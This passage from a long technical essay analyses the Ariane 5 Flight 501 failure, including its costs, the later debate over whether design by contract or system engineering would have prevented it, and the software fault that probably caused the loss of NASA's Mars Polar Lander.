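Published costs of the accident differ, partly because they measure different things. In September 1996, ESA's *Qualification of Ariane-5 plan of action for a resumption of flights* (1996) estimated the financial impact up to the end of the rocket's qualification at 288 million ECU (the European currency unit that preceded the euro). In December, ESA (1996) raised the additional expenditure to 313 million ECU. Le Lann put the loss at about 1.9 billion French francs, or $370 million, and the delay at one year. Furniss, a journalist for FlightGlobal, reported that the failure would cost ESA over $360 million in a programme worth $7 billion, while another FlightGlobal article put the loss at $366 million. The figure in Aviation Week's *Mid-April reflight for Ariane 5; get-well costs $384 million* is for the recovery effort.

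At the exchange rates of the time, $366 million and 1.9 billion francs are both close to 288 million ECU, so several of these numbers are probably ESA's first estimate in other currencies. If so, they are the cost of qualifying Ariane 5, not the value of the rocket and satellites that blew up. Berry told his audience that an error in Ariane cost "five billion", presumably francs, but did not say what that included.

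ESA turned the Board's 14 recommendations into a plan with more than 40 items. The engineers switched off the alignment function after lift-off, removed the other functions the SRI did not need in flight, and changed the software so that exceptions no longer stopped the processor. If the processor stopped anyway, the SRI would hold its last valid values. The simulation facility could now connect to a real SRI processor and to a gyro platform on a turntable, so it could run roughly the tests that the programme had abandoned in 1992. The programme also made its lead contractor, the Industrial Architect, responsible for the software inside each piece of equipment.

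To find other errors of the same kind, the Board also asked the programme to identify every implicit assumption the flight software made about the values it would receive, and to check the range of every variable. It also asked for trajectory data in all specifications and test requirements. ESA's analysis of the remaining software found no fundamental problem. The second Ariane 5 flew on 30 October 1997 and reached a lower orbit than planned because the first-stage engine stopped slightly early, according to FlightGlobal's *Success of Ariane 5 buoys Europe despite low orbit*.

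### Whether every part met its specification

The Board said that the supplier "was only following the specification given to it" when it made the SRI stop after an exception, but it also blamed the loss on "specification and design errors" in the SRI's software. These statements are hard to reconcile. The table shows what is known about the parts involved.

| Part | What it did | Whether it met its specification |
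|---|---|---|
| SRI units | Shut down after an exception | Yes, as far as the shutdown goes |
| Code that converted BH | Raised an exception when BH was too large | It broke no requirement that the Board mentions, but the Board calls it a design error |
| On-board computer | Steered by diagnostic data | The Board does not say |
| Nozzles | Swivelled as commanded | Nothing suggests otherwise |
| Self-destruct system | Destroyed the rocket when the boosters separated | Yes |

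Judging the specification and the software separately resolves part of the conflict. The specification required a shutdown after any exception and did not include the Ariane 5 trajectory. Those are errors in the specification, and a unit that reproduces them has not failed in the sense used here.

The unprotected conversion is harder to classify. The specification did not require engineers to leave it unprotected, and the Board attributed the exception to a design error, not a random failure. But the engineers' customers agreed to the choice, and it did no harm under any conditions that the SRI's specification mentioned. On the definition used here, it was therefore not a component failure either, though it came close.

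One could reasonably object that the specification must also have required the SRI to supply attitude data during flight, so the unit met one requirement and violated another when it stopped doing so. The Board describes the units as "still healthy" when they switched off, but elsewhere says that the active one "failed". Its public report paraphrases the specification without reproducing it, so readers cannot tell whether the requirement to supply data applied only under stated flight conditions. If it did, the SRI met its specification in full.

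ESA classified the faults differently. De Dalmau and Gigou list three "design faults" in the SRI software: the alignment function that continued after lift-off, the variable that overflowed, and the shutdown. They include the shutdown even though the specification required it. It can be both a design fault and a requirement, because a design decision by the people who planned the launcher's response to failures reaches the SRI's supplier as a specification. Le Lann argued that none of these were software errors.

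Not every part of Ariane 5 met its specification. For example, contamination inside the fairing that covered the satellites was about 3 milligrams per square metre, above the limit of 2, and vibration at the main engine's mounting exceeded its specified level, but neither contributed to the loss. The narrower claim that no part in the chain of events is known to have violated its specification holds up fairly well. It is weakest for the on-board computer. The SRI reported its failure on the data bus, as it was supposed to, but the Board does not explain what the on-board computer was supposed to do with such a report when the standby SRI had already stopped. ESA's repair plan included a review of how the rocket handles double failures and a complete list of the information that could travel over the bus between the equipment and the on-board computers, so it seems likely that nobody had properly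 worked this out before the first flight.

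## The dispute over the lesson of Ariane 5, 1996 to 2005

The Inquiry Board traced the loss of Ariane 5 to specification and design errors in the software of the inertial reference system (SRI). Engineers and researchers argued about that finding for the next nine years, although they mostly agreed on the events. In *Ariane 5: Who Dunnit?* (1997), Nuseibeh, a lecturer at Imperial College London, collected the explanations he had heard. Programmers blamed a programming error, designers blamed a design error, requirements engineers blamed poor analysis of changed requirements, test engineers blamed the testing, and project managers blamed the management. Nuseibeh thought all of these explanations were valid, but added that the people offering them were researchers and that practitioners were much less keen to accept the blame.

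### A contract for the conversion

Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, called the loss a "reuse specification error". They did not blame management, because the Board had found systematic procedures in place, or the SRI's programming language, Ada, which could have caught the exception. They thought more testing might have helped, but that no team can test everything. They found it unacceptable that engineers had reused a module without any precise statement of the inputs it could accept.

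Their remedy was design by contract, a method Meyer had built into his programming language, Eiffel. The programmer gives each routine a precondition, which the caller must guarantee, and a postcondition, which the routine guarantees in return. A precondition is an assumption of use written in a form that a computer can check. Jézéquel and Meyer sketched a precondition for the conversion of the horizontal bias (BH), requiring that BH not exceed a constant called Maximum_bias.

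Ken Garlington, a Lockheed Martin engineer who had worked on flight control software for the F-16 and F-22 fighters, found in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* (1997) that this contract would not have caught the error. The sketch took a whole number as its input, but the SRI failed while converting a floating-point number to a whole one, before the check would have run. The sketch also had no lower limit, although a value below −32,768 overflows too. The right value for Maximum_bias also depends on scaling, because engineers often multiply a quantity by a fixed factor so that its expected range fills the integer format.

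A contract that meets these objections might look like this in Eiffel:

```
convert (horizontal_bias: REAL_64): INTEGER_16
    require
        not_too_low:  horizontal_bias * Scale >= -32768
        not_too_high: horizontal_bias * Scale <= 32767
    do
        ...
    ensure
        accurate: (Result - horizontal_bias * Scale).abs <= 0.5
    end
```

The lines under "require" are the precondition. The line under "ensure" is the postcondition, which limits the difference between the stored number and the scaled bias to half a unit. The dots stand for the conversion.

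Garlington gave an example in which the 16-bit format covers biases from −25 to 25 and the largest bias on Ariane 4 is 20. The scale factor is then about 1,310, so the program stores a bias of 20 as roughly 26,200, below the maximum of 32,767. If the bias grew five times as fast on Ariane 5, in proportion to horizontal velocity, it would reach 100, four times the conversion's limit.

Whoever reused the SRI would have needed several facts to discover this before the flight, and no single organisation was naturally responsible for knowing all of them.

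| What the reuser must know | Who was best placed to know it |
|---|---|
| The limit of the 16-bit format and the scale | The SRI's supplier |
| How the SRI calculates BH from the velocity it senses | The SRI's supplier |
| That the calculation continues for about 40 seconds after lift-off | The supplier and the Ariane programme, which had chosen the period |
| How fast Ariane 5 moves horizontally during those seconds | The launcher's designers |

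The contract gives only the limit and the scale. To check that the contract holds, the reuser has to calculate the largest BH the trajectory produces and compare it with the limit. Jézéquel and Meyer were confident that a quality assurance team would have done this routinely. On whether contracts would have prevented the crash, they answered "probably yes".

### What the contract would have needed

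Garlington doubted the "probably". The programmers would have had to write the precondition correctly, although people on the same project had misjudged BH. Reviewers with the right expertise would have had to look at the source code, which in his experience senior system engineers often avoid in favour of ordinary documents. They would also have needed to have the Ariane 5 trajectory to hand and to examine this precondition properly among many others. If each of these five steps had, say, an independent 80 per cent chance of success, all five would succeed only about a third of the time. Garlington offered no figures, and nobody has measured the chances.

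Garlington's best point is about the missing trajectory. Without it, a reviewer at the supplier who read "at most 25" would have had nothing to compare it with. A reviewer at the lead contractor could have obtained the trajectory, but the lead contractor had taken part in the decision to omit it, and Garlington doubted that its staff would have questioned a choice that everyone had accepted.

Jézéquel and Meyer also suggested that engineers could switch the checks on during testing. This would have achieved little, because nobody tested the SRI with Ariane 5's trajectory. Such a test would have revealed the error even without a contract, since the unchanged software failed in the simulations after the accident. Leaving the checks on in flight would not have saved the rocket either, because a violated precondition raises an exception, which would also have shut the SRI down. Jézéquel and Meyer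 themselves thought the programme would probably have switched the checks off to save computing time.

Garlington also warned that extra checks change a program's timing, so tests with the checks on can miss faults in the version that flies. He had documented Ada compilers that produced wrong code when programmers suppressed the checks. Nick Leaton replied in the online debate that nobody should write safety-critical software with a compiler they don't trust.

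In his reply to Garlington, Jézéquel conceded that design by contract was neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent the loss, and wrote that engineers needed to check a component's specification before reusing it. This claim is weaker than the earlier "probably yes", but better. Tools can extract contracts from source code into a separate specification, and an engineer who wanted to put the Ariane 4 SRI into Ariane 5 could have checked that specification against the new rocket. Garlington's argument is strongest against reviewers at the supplier, who lacked the trajectory, whereas an engineer working on the launcher could have asked for it.

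The choice of programming language matters less. Robert Dewar, a strong advocate of Ada, accepted that the accident shows the value of complete interfaces but found the case for Eiffel "entirely unconvincing", because almost any extra care in this area would have prevented the crash. Tom DeMarco, a software consultant, took nearly the opposite view. In a letter that Jézéquel and Meyer reproduce, he wrote that hardly any other defence was likely to catch such a problem. The Board's findings support Dewar, since a ground test with the right trajectory would have caught the fault.

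A practical argument remains for putting such conditions in the language. Ted Velkoff, another participant, had once written them as comments in about 4,000 lines of Ada and 4,000 of C++, and had written the checks by hand. This worked, but he had to keep the comments and checks consistent himself, and he guessed that most programmers on a large team would not bother. He also thought programmers write conditions more carefully when the computer can check them. He noted that this was one person's experience.

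### System engineering and the software engineers

Le Lann, of the French computing research institute INRIA, had already challenged the Board's verdict in December 1996. He argued that the software engineers made no error that contributed to the loss, because they had correctly implemented an incomplete specification. He distinguished variables internal to a program from those that depend on the world outside it. A programmer can decide how much room a loop counter needs, but the range of BH depends on how fast the rocket flies, and he saw no reason why a software engineer should be responsible for that.

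Le Lann tested the Board's wording by imagining that a chip, instead of a program, had done the conversion, with the same 16 bits for the result. Flight 501 would have failed in the same way, and the Board would have reported a hardware design error. He thought that label would be as meaningless as the one the Board chose, because the mistake was that the system's designers had allowed too little room for the result.

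He found mistakes at three stages of system engineering:

- In capturing the requirements, nobody had listed the variables that depend on the flight, stated that alignment should stop at lift-off, or specified which SRI failures the rocket had to survive.
- In design, the programme relied on two identical SRIs, and the on-board computer had no separate task for handling error messages, so it took them for flight data.
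- In dimensioning, which means giving sizes and quantities their values, it allowed too little room for BH and assumed without proof that two SRIs were enough.

The number of units needed depends on how they fail. If a failed unit goes silent, f + 1 units are enough to survive f failures, or two for a single failure. If a failed unit can send wrong data, the good units must outvote it, which takes at least 2f + 1 units, or three for a single failure. The SRIs kept transmitting after they had failed, so on this reasoning two were too few. Le Lann acknowledged that a third identical unit would not have saved Flight 501. He thought engineers should either prove that the units' shared design contains no such fault or use units of different designs.

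He wanted engineers to prove, before building anything, that if every module meets its specification then the whole system meets its requirements. In a component-interaction accident, every module meets its specification but the system still fails to meet its requirements. Under the same approach, engineers can reuse a design for a new problem if the problem it was proved for is at least as demanding. An SRI proved only for Ariane 4's velocities would not have met that condition for Ariane 5, and somebody would have had to ask a flight engineer for the new range of BH.

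Le Lann's rule is stricter than the contract. In Garlington's example, the precondition limits BH to 25, so a rocket whose BH peaked at 23 would satisfy it. But engineers had examined Ariane 4 only for a range of 20, so under Le Lann's rule they would have to dimension the system again.

Le Lann's defence of the software engineers seems right about Ariane 5's velocities but goes too far on the 16-bit limit. The engineers could not be expected to know the trajectory, but somebody on the software side knew that BH had to fit into 16 bits, and the project had listed it among seven variables that might overflow. The Board wanted equipment specifications to declare such limits, and a launcher designer cannot declare a limit that arises inside a supplier's program. Le Lann's proofs would also depend on somebody thinking to list BH as a variable that the flight affects. Garlington found the same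 weakness in the contract, though a method that demands a complete list would at least prompt engineers to consider whether BH belongs on it.

He wrote a follow-up, *The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5*, because there was still no widespread agreement on what kind of failure it had been. In it he thanked Peter Ladkin, a professor of computer networks at the University of Bielefeld, for helping him present the argument.

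Ladkin took a position between the two sides. In *The Ariane 5 Failure*, his page on the accident, he called Le Lann's argument compelling. He classed the loss as a requirements error because nobody had carried the limit on BH over from Ariane 4 into Ariane 5's requirements, where it would have conflicted with the trajectory. He thought that Jézéquel and Meyer should have reached the same conclusion, since they had ruled out a design error, and that it made little sense for them to propose changing the design of individual modules.

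Ladkin still wanted the assumption documented in the code. If a language forces programmers to handle every exception, they can leave BH unprotected only by writing a handler that does nothing. A safety review could then require them to mark every such handler for inspection. He accepted that inspectors might miss one and that other measures would also have worked.

The Ariane programme had already done something similar when its partners agreed which variables to leave unprotected. An inspector who asked about an empty handler would have been told that BH had a large margin, and could not have disproved this without the Ariane 5 trajectory. The marked handler would mainly have helped outside reviewers, who never learned of the decision to leave some variables unprotected.

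### A requirement from older gyros

In 2005 Colin O'Halloran, a member of the Inquiry Board, presented new information in a Newcastle workshop paper, *Ariane 5: Learning from Failure*. According to the summary in *Ariane notes* (Ladkin, 2005), the fault lay in a separate "quick alignment" function, meant for use when a countdown was halted. The original Ariane 4 unit had mechanical gyros, and its quick alignment was written in assembler, a language close to machine instructions. To improve reliability, engineers replaced this unit with one based on laser gyros and wrote new software for it in Ada. The calculation that later overflowed made little sense with laser gyros, and the Board's best guess was that it had served the mechanical ones.

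If so, the calculation was already redundant on Ariane 4, and nobody had removed it from the requirements when the gyros changed. O'Halloran called this a subtle "re-use" of the old requirements, as distinct from ordinary software reuse. Ariane 5 had no use for quick alignment, but he thought it unclear whether anyone could have known this when the engineers wrote the SRI's requirements, because later design decisions may have made it unnecessary.

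Ladkin concluded that there had been no software reuse, only re-implementation, since none of the old assembler code seemed to survive. That is true of the earlier change of gyros but not of the later move to Ariane 5, which took over the Ada software almost unchanged. Furniss reported that the SRI had flown on 57 successful Ariane 4 launches. If that count includes launches with the older mechanical unit, the software that failed had flown on fewer than 57.

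### Unwritten, hidden or never compared

These labels reflect a disagreement about what happened to the assumption that BH would stay within 16 bits. Engineers may have left it unwritten, recorded it where reviewers could not see it, or never checked it against the new flight.

Jézéquel and Meyer came close to holding two of these views at once. They complained that the module had no precise specification, but also said that an obscure part of a document stated the 16-bit requirement. The Board found that the SRI's specification did not mention the limit, so in that sense it was unwritten. But the Board also found that the partners had agreed on a reason for leaving BH unprotected, which it called "obscured" from outside reviewers. As Garlington noted, the Board's wording leaves it unclear whether any document stated this reason plainly. The reason was also a justification for omitting a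 check, which is different from a rule that BH must fit into 16 bits.

The Board's word "obscured" supports the view that the assumption was hidden, though only from outsiders. It does not explain why the partners, who had discussed BH, did not reconsider the assumption for Ariane 5. Even a clear comment in the code might not have been widely read. Robert Eachus, a contributor to an Ada discussion group, claimed in 2003 that the programmers who simulated the SRI never saw the alignment code, because simulating it was not part of their contract. His account is unconfirmed, but it fits ESA's admission that the simulations left out the alignment function.

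The findings best support the view that nobody compared the limit with Ariane 5's trajectory, because the Board found no use of that trajectory in either the analysis of BH or the tests of the SRI. The partners could have stated the limit prominently in the SRI's specification and still lost the rocket if nobody checked it. A test of the SRI on the new trajectory would have exposed the problem even if the limit had not been written down.

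The comparison was weak on Ariane 4 too. Jézéquel and Meyer described the old analysis as correct for that rocket. Nuseibeh thought the engineers were right to leave BH unprotected at the time, and that the decision became wrong only because nobody reviewed the risk as the requirements changed. But the Board found that the engineers had never fully worked out BH's values after lift-off, which is evidence against both views.

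Weyuker (1998), in *Testing component-based software*, warned that reuse may save companies less than they expect, because they need to validate components in their new environments, which can be expensive. The Ariane programme avoided some of that expense by leaving real SRIs out of its full simulations.

A written limit is still useful, because a test covers only the trajectories that somebody tries. An engineer can check any new trajectory against a written limit by calculation. The Board asked for both tests and written limits. Its recommendations, as ESA published them, include a separate qualification review for the software in every piece of equipment, with the programme's lead contractor taking part. Such a review would bring together the company that knew the limit on BH and the one that knew the trajectory.

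## Mars Polar Lander, December 1999

On Ariane 5, the company that knew the software's limit and the company that knew the trajectory never compared the two. Something similar happened three years later within a single project, NASA's Mars Polar Lander. Engineers had measured a brief false signal from the sensors in the lander's legs when the legs unfolded, but the people who wrote the landing software did not know about it. On 3 December 1999 the software probably treated such a signal as a touchdown and stopped the engines 40 metres above Mars.

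Lockheed Martin Astronautics built the lander, and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) managed the project for NASA. As the spacecraft turned to enter the atmosphere, its antenna swung away from Earth and the signal stopped, as planned. Controllers expected a touchdown 12 minutes later and a first transmission 24 minutes after that. They heard nothing from the lander, or from two small probes called Deep Space 2 that had travelled with it.

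A JPL board chaired by John Casani examined the possible technical causes of the loss and published JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000). A team chaired by Thomas Young oversaw that work and reviewed how NASA had managed its recent Mars and deep-space missions.

### Detecting the ground

Each of the three legs carried a magnetic sensor that switched on when the leg touched the ground. The lander had to stop its engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or it might tip over, so the program stopped them as soon as any one sensor switched on.

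The program read each sensor 100 times a second and counted a leg as landed only after two consecutive "on" readings. It also checked the sensors for faults once, when the radar measured a height of 40 metres. The lander was still in the air at that height, so the program would treat any sensor that was on as faulty and ignore it from then on. The program could stop the engines only after this check.

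In simplified form, the logic that JPL's board published looks like this:

```
about 12 minutes before reaching 40 metres, once:
    for each leg:   landed = FALSE,  health = GOOD
    enabled = FALSE

every 10 milliseconds:
    for each leg:
        last = current
        current = sensor reading
        landed = FALSE               <- missing on Mars Polar Lander
        if last and current:   landed = TRUE
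        if landed and health is GOOD and enabled:   stop the engines

at 40 metres, once:
    for each leg:
        if last and current:   health = FAILED
    enabled = TRUE
```

Engineers added the marked line to the software for the next lander, which NASA planned to launch in 2001. Without it, the program never set "landed" back to FALSE after two readings had made it TRUE.

The legs unfolded while the lander was hanging from its parachute, and the jolt could switch a sensor on for several milliseconds, a brief signal that engineers call a transient. The table shows the readings for one leg through a transient of 26.5 milliseconds, with the first reading taken 3 milliseconds after the transient begins.

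| Moment | last | current | landed | health | enabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the leg unfolds | FALSE | FALSE | FALSE | GOOD | FALSE |
| 3 ms into the transient | FALSE | TRUE | FALSE | GOOD | FALSE |
| 13 ms | TRUE | TRUE | TRUE | GOOD | FALSE |
| 23 ms | TRUE | TRUE | TRUE | GOOD | FALSE |
| 33 ms, transient over | TRUE | FALSE | TRUE | GOOD | FALSE |
| 43 ms | FALSE | FALSE | TRUE | GOOD | FALSE |
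| Health check at 40 metres, about a minute later | FALSE | FALSE | TRUE | GOOD | TRUE |
| Next reading: engines stop | FALSE | FALSE | TRUE | GOOD | TRUE |

The sensor was working normally again by the time of the health check, so it passed. But "landed" was still TRUE, so the program stopped the engines when touchdown detection was enabled. If the missing line had been included, "landed" would have gone back to FALSE at 33 milliseconds and the descent would have continued.

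A sensor stuck in the "on" position would have done no harm, because it would have failed the health check and the program would have relied on the sensors on the other two legs. Lockheed Martin's engineers had tested this case successfully, which gave them some confidence in the software. They had not prepared for a working sensor that switched on at the wrong time.

### How long the false signal had to last

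Whether a transient set "landed" depended on its length and on when the readings happened to fall. Call the length d milliseconds. Nothing ties the readings to the moment a leg snaps into place, so if the transient lasts at least 10 milliseconds, the first reading inside it is equally likely to fall anywhere in its first 10 milliseconds. If it falls at time u, the next reading comes at u + 10, and that one is inside the transient only if u is less than d − 10. The chance of two consecutive "on" readings is therefore:

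- 0 if d is below 10;
- (d − 10) / 10 if d is between 10 and 20;
- 1 if d is above 20.

Deployment tests with the lander's own legs and with a development model had produced transients with mean durations of 5 to 33 milliseconds, so some were too short to be detected and others would always have been detected. Six tests showed no transient, but the engineers suspected a problem with the sensor or the leg. They also worried that the development model's legs had unfolded too often to be representative, since the flight legs unfolded for only the third time at Mars. They therefore ran two more tests with a 2001 lander in a vacuum chamber at Martian temperatures.

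| Test | Leg position | Transient (ms) | Chance of a false landing signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0° | 12 | 0.2 |
| First | 120° | 26.5 | 1 |
| First | 240° | 7.3 | 0 |
| Second | 0° | 16 | 0.6 |
| Second | 120° | 12 | 0.2 |
| Second | 240° | 25 | 1 |

A signal from one leg was enough to stop the engines, so both tests would have ended in a crash. JPL's board also treated the 16-millisecond transient as certain to cause a shutdown. By the formula, it would only probably have caused one, but the 25-millisecond transient in the same test certainly would have.

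Shutting down the engines on a signal from any one leg protected the lander against tipping over on a slope and against a dead sensor, but it also made a shutdown from a false signal more likely. If all three legs had produced 12-millisecond transients at independent times, each would have had a 20 per cent chance of causing a shutdown, and the chance that at least one did so would have been 1 − 0.8³, or 49 per cent.

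Young gave reporters a slightly different count, saying that the sensors had tripped in four out of five tests on the 2001 lander (Harwood, 2000, *NASA orders sweeping changes after Mars failures*). That small sample is compatible with a true rate from about 30 to 99 per cent. The measured durations are better evidence, because each full test in the vacuum chamber produced at least one transient longer than 20 milliseconds, long enough that the program was certain to detect it. JPL's board called a premature shutdown "likely" in one place and "almost a certainty" in another, in both cases assuming the lander had survived that far.

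### The fall from 40 metres

At 40 metres the lander was descending at about 13 metres per second. Martian gravity is three-eighths of the Earth's, or about 3.7 metres per second squared. If the engines stop there and the thin air is ignored, the speed at impact is

v = √(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40) = √465 ≈ 21.6 metres per second

The fall would have lasted a little over two seconds. The lander was supposed to touch down at 2.4 metres per second, so it hit the ground with about 80 times the energy its legs were meant to absorb. JPL's board gives the impact speed as 22 metres per second in some places and 20 in another. The calculation supports 22, and *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* (Casani, 2000) gives the same figure.

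The two investigations also disagree about the height at which the legs unfolded. JPL's board gives about 1,500 metres, while the timeline in NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Report* (2000) gives 4,800 metres. The second figure looks right, because the legs unfolded before the lander left its parachute, which the same timeline puts at 1,500 metres. The difference does not affect the fault, since both heights are far above 40 metres.

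### The sentence that did not flow down

Engineers wrote the system requirements for touchdown sensing in September 1996, and these then had to be carried over into the software specification. The two documents compare as follows.

| System requirements | Software specification |
|---|---|
| Read the sensors 100 times a second, starting before entry so that the processor's load stays constant | Check each sensor 100 times a second during entry, descent and landing |
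| Do not use the sensor data until 12 metres above the surface (later changed to 40) | No equivalent |
| Test each sensor before using its data, with two readings, and disregard one that seems to have failed | On enabling touchdown detection, mark a sensor as bad if two consecutive readings show touchdown |
| Determine touchdown from two consecutive readings of a single sensor | Generate the landing event from two consecutive touchdown readings of any one good sensor |

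The sentence about height was meant to protect the lander against faulty sensors and possible transients, but it mentioned neither. The software specification left the sentence out, and because the engineers tested the software against its stated requirements, the tests left it out too.

The program was required to start reading the sensors early because sudden changes in the processor's load had caused trouble on other missions. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant the program was already reading the sensors when the legs unfolded. JPL's board thought in hindsight that it would have been better not to read them at all above 40 metres.

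The missing sentence may not fully explain the loss, because the programmers had implemented part of it anyway. Their program could not stop the engines above 40 metres. A programmer who read "the use of the touchdown sensor data shall not begin" might well have thought that this restriction was enough and overlooked the value stored from earlier readings. JPL's board wrote only that the omission "may have" led the designers to leave out the reset. A test written for the sentence could still have exposed the error if the tester had switched a sensor on and off above 40 metres and then let the simulated descent continue.

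### Whether the software met its specification

The touchdown software complied with the wording of its specification. It read the sensors at the right rate, ran the health check, and generated a landing event from two consecutive readings of a good sensor. The specification did not state when those two readings had to occur, though one can object that a landing event plainly implies that the spacecraft has landed.

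The software did not meet the system requirement, because it stopped the engines based on readings taken long before the lander descended to 40 metres. The difference between the system and software requirements explains why the two investigations seem to contradict each other. JPL's board judged the software by what the system's designers had intended and wrote that it was "not properly implemented". Young's team, in NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000), found no software requirement to clear false signals before using the sensor data. The team still named inadequate software design and system testing as the underlying cause.

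The sensors do not seem to have failed either. JPL's board described the momentary signal as characteristic of them, and neither investigation gives evidence that it exceeded a limit in their specification. By the definitions used here, the loss of Mars Polar Lander was probably a component-interaction accident, the kind that Leveson designed her hazard analysis to find.

The investigators also found what looks like an ordinary software failure, in the program that should have switched to a spare radio receiver if the main one failed. If the main receiver broke down during the descent, the program would wait for a command to arrive through that broken receiver before counting down to the switch. The tests missed this because the engineers always sent commands after the simulated landing to set up the fault, which they could not have done through a dead receiver. The error cannot explain the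 lander's permanent silence, because another stored sequence would have switched receivers a few days after landing.

### Five occasions to find the fault

The project had several chances to find the problem before the landing. The first came on 16 June 1997, when engineers tested the unfolding of the legs and recorded the transient, but nobody recognised that it mattered.

Two weeks later, on 30 June, programmers and reviewers held a formal walkthrough of the touchdown code. Everyone required to attend did, but the engineer responsible for the sensors was not there. JPL's board thought he would probably have known about the transient and could have told the programmers. It recommended that such engineers attend reviews of any software that uses their equipment.

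The requirements did not change after the leg tests, and the board could only suggest possible reasons. The mechanical engineers may not have passed on their results in time. Even if they had, a systems engineer might have assumed that the 40-metre rule already prevented the problem. The software engineers may never have explained their logic to the mechanical engineers, who would then have had no reason to worry about a signal lasting a fiftieth of a second.

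The best opportunity to catch the problem came on 4 June 1998, when engineers unfolded the legs on the complete spacecraft with the flight software running. The software registered nothing, either then or when technicians pushed up on the footpads to imitate a landing, because an error in a wiring drawing had caused the sensors to be connected wrongly. The technicians corrected the wiring and pushed on the footpads again, and this time the sensors responded, but nobody repeated the test of unfolding the legs.

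The footpad check showed that the signal from a real touchdown would reach the computer, but it could not show what happened during deployment, because pushing on a foot does not reproduce the jolt of a leg snapping open. JPL's board said that repeating the system test "might" have revealed the error, while Young said that the system test should have revealed it. The board's caution seems justified, because the false value had no visible effect until the program enabled touchdown detection at 40 metres. To find the error, engineers would have had to inspect the stored value or continue the simulated descent to that height. *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (NASA, 2001), the agency's official lesson from the case, advises engineers to repeat a test after correcting its deficiencies or changing the hardware or software, unless they have a clear reason not to.

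The last opportunity to catch the error came in the autumn of 1999, after NASA had lost the lander's companion spacecraft, Mars Climate Orbiter. JPL assembled more than 50 senior engineers to look for anything that might also destroy the lander. Their fault tree for the landing included a premature signal from the touchdown sensors, so they had identified the right failure. They checked it against Lockheed Martin's description of the software's design and testing and had no concerns. Their final report is dated 1 December, two days before the landing.

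This episode seems to me the most instructive in the whole case.

The engineers accepted an incorrect account of how the program was supposed to behave. Running the program with a brief "on" signal would have taken little effort once somebody had thought to check.

A test engineer ran that test by accident in January 2000. During a simulated descent on the 2001 lander, he pressed the button that simulated touchdown too early, noticed his mistake and let go. He was surprised when the engines later shut down prematurely. The failure analysis uncovered the missing line. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions*, engineers corrected the problem on the new lander.

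*Mars Polar Lander Fault Identification Using Model-based Testing* (2002) describes a more systematic method that also found the potential fault. Researchers modelled the requirements of the touchdown software and used a set of tools to generate tests from the model. They did this after the investigators had published the cause, so the result is weak evidence that a team in 1997 would have modelled the right requirement.

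### Money and staff

NASA was then pursuing a policy called "faster, better, cheaper", which its administrator Daniel Goldin had introduced in 1992. The policy's model success was Mars Pathfinder, which landed in 1997. NASA developed the Polar Lander and the Climate Orbiter as a single project, Mars '98, for slightly less than Pathfinder alone had cost. The costs below are in millions of 1999 dollars and exclude launch and operations.

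| | Pathfinder | Mars '98 |
|---|---|---|
| Project management | 11 | 5 |
| Mission engineering and preparation for operations | 10 | 6 |
| Spacecraft | 134 | 133 |
| Science and instruments | 14 | 37 |
| Rover | 25 | none |
| Other | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 196 | 188 |

Young's team concluded that Mars '98 was underfunded by at least 30 per cent, even after allowing for the savings from building two spacecraft together. The launch date, rocket, budget and scientific goals were fixed, so managers could deal with problems only by taking more risk. JPL assigned about ten people to the project and relied on Lockheed Martin for daily supervision. Many Lockheed Martin developers worked 60 hours a week for long periods, and a few worked 80.

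Many key technical areas had only one person each. JPL's board thought that these conditions had broken down communication between groups and left people too little time to consider the side effects of their decisions. This fits the history of the leg sensors, where one group had the measurement and another needed it. Young's team also listed incomplete system testing among the shortcuts that the project took under pressure.

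Money is only part of the explanation. The Ariane 5 programme had a far larger budget, yet nobody noticed a similar gap there. More staff on Mars '98 would have made it more likely that somebody connected the leg test with the software, but would not have guaranteed it. JPL's board warned against rejecting all of the project's cheaper methods out of hand.

Young said that Lockheed Martin had to accept a significant share of the responsibility, because it had promised more than it could deliver and had not formally warned JPL of the growing risks. Ed Weiler, NASA's head of science, accepted some of the blame on NASA's behalf and told reporters that the agency had asked JPL to "do the impossible".

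### How certain the cause is

No data from the descent exist. The project had decided to spend money only on what directly helped the lander to land, so it left out a radio link for the descent. JPL's board considered this defensible for the project but indefensible for the Mars programme, since later landers might have the same fault. Analysts searched images taken from Mars orbit, covering more than 300 square kilometres, but found no conclusive trace of the lander, which would have filled only one or two pixels.

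JPL's board examined 33 ways the mission could have failed. It classed two as implausible, 24 as possible but contrary to the evidence, and seven as plausible, meaning that nothing in the design, tests or flight data ruled them out. The board did not intend "plausible" as a measure of probability. It named the engine shutdown as the most probable cause and wrote that there was "little doubt" about it.

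The other six plausible causes compete with the shutdown in different ways. Three of them could have happened only at touchdown or afterwards:

- The surface was beyond what the lander's design could handle.
- The landing site was not survivable, for example because of a steep slope or a large rock.
- The parachute or the shell attached to it came down on the lander.

If the engines stopped at 40 metres, none of these matters, because the lander was already doomed. The remaining three are a heat shield damaged by a micrometeoroid, and a loss of control during the powered descent, either from dynamic effects or from a shift in the centre of mass. Any of these could have destroyed the lander before the radar measured 40 metres. The probability that the software caused the loss is thus

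P(lander reaches 40 metres in working order) × P(at least one leg gives a false landing signal)

The leg tests make it highly likely that the engines stopped early if the lander reached powered descent, but nobody has measured the probability that it got that far. Young's team likewise concluded that if the lander did reach powered descent, it almost certainly crashed because its engines stopped.

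The silence of the two Deep Space 2 probes is a reason for some caution about the engine-shutdown explanation, because a shutdown on the lander cannot account for it. A failure of the spacecraft to separate from its cruise stage would explain all three losses. JPL's board examined that possibility closely and could not rule it out, but thought it unlikely because engineers had tested the separation circuits before launch and found them working. The probes could also plausibly have failed for separate reasons. The project never tested a complete, powered probe in an impact, and Young's team concluded that the probes were not ready for launch.

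Later work on the same design adds a little more doubt. NASA postponed the 2001 landing indefinitely, and the Phoenix mission later used its lander. In *Detailed Look at the Next Mars Lander*, Edward Sedivy, who managed Phoenix for Lockheed Martin, said nobody had fully appreciated at the start how much effort it would take to understand the inherited designs. According to NASA's *Zealots and Skeptics* (2013), the Phoenix engineers found and corrected more than a dozen further problems in the landing system, including radar discrepancies and loads that earlier analyses had underestimated. Some of these problems may also have been present on Mars Polar Lander, but others could have come from the new conditions of the Phoenix mission.

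## Three further losses and the accident theories that followed

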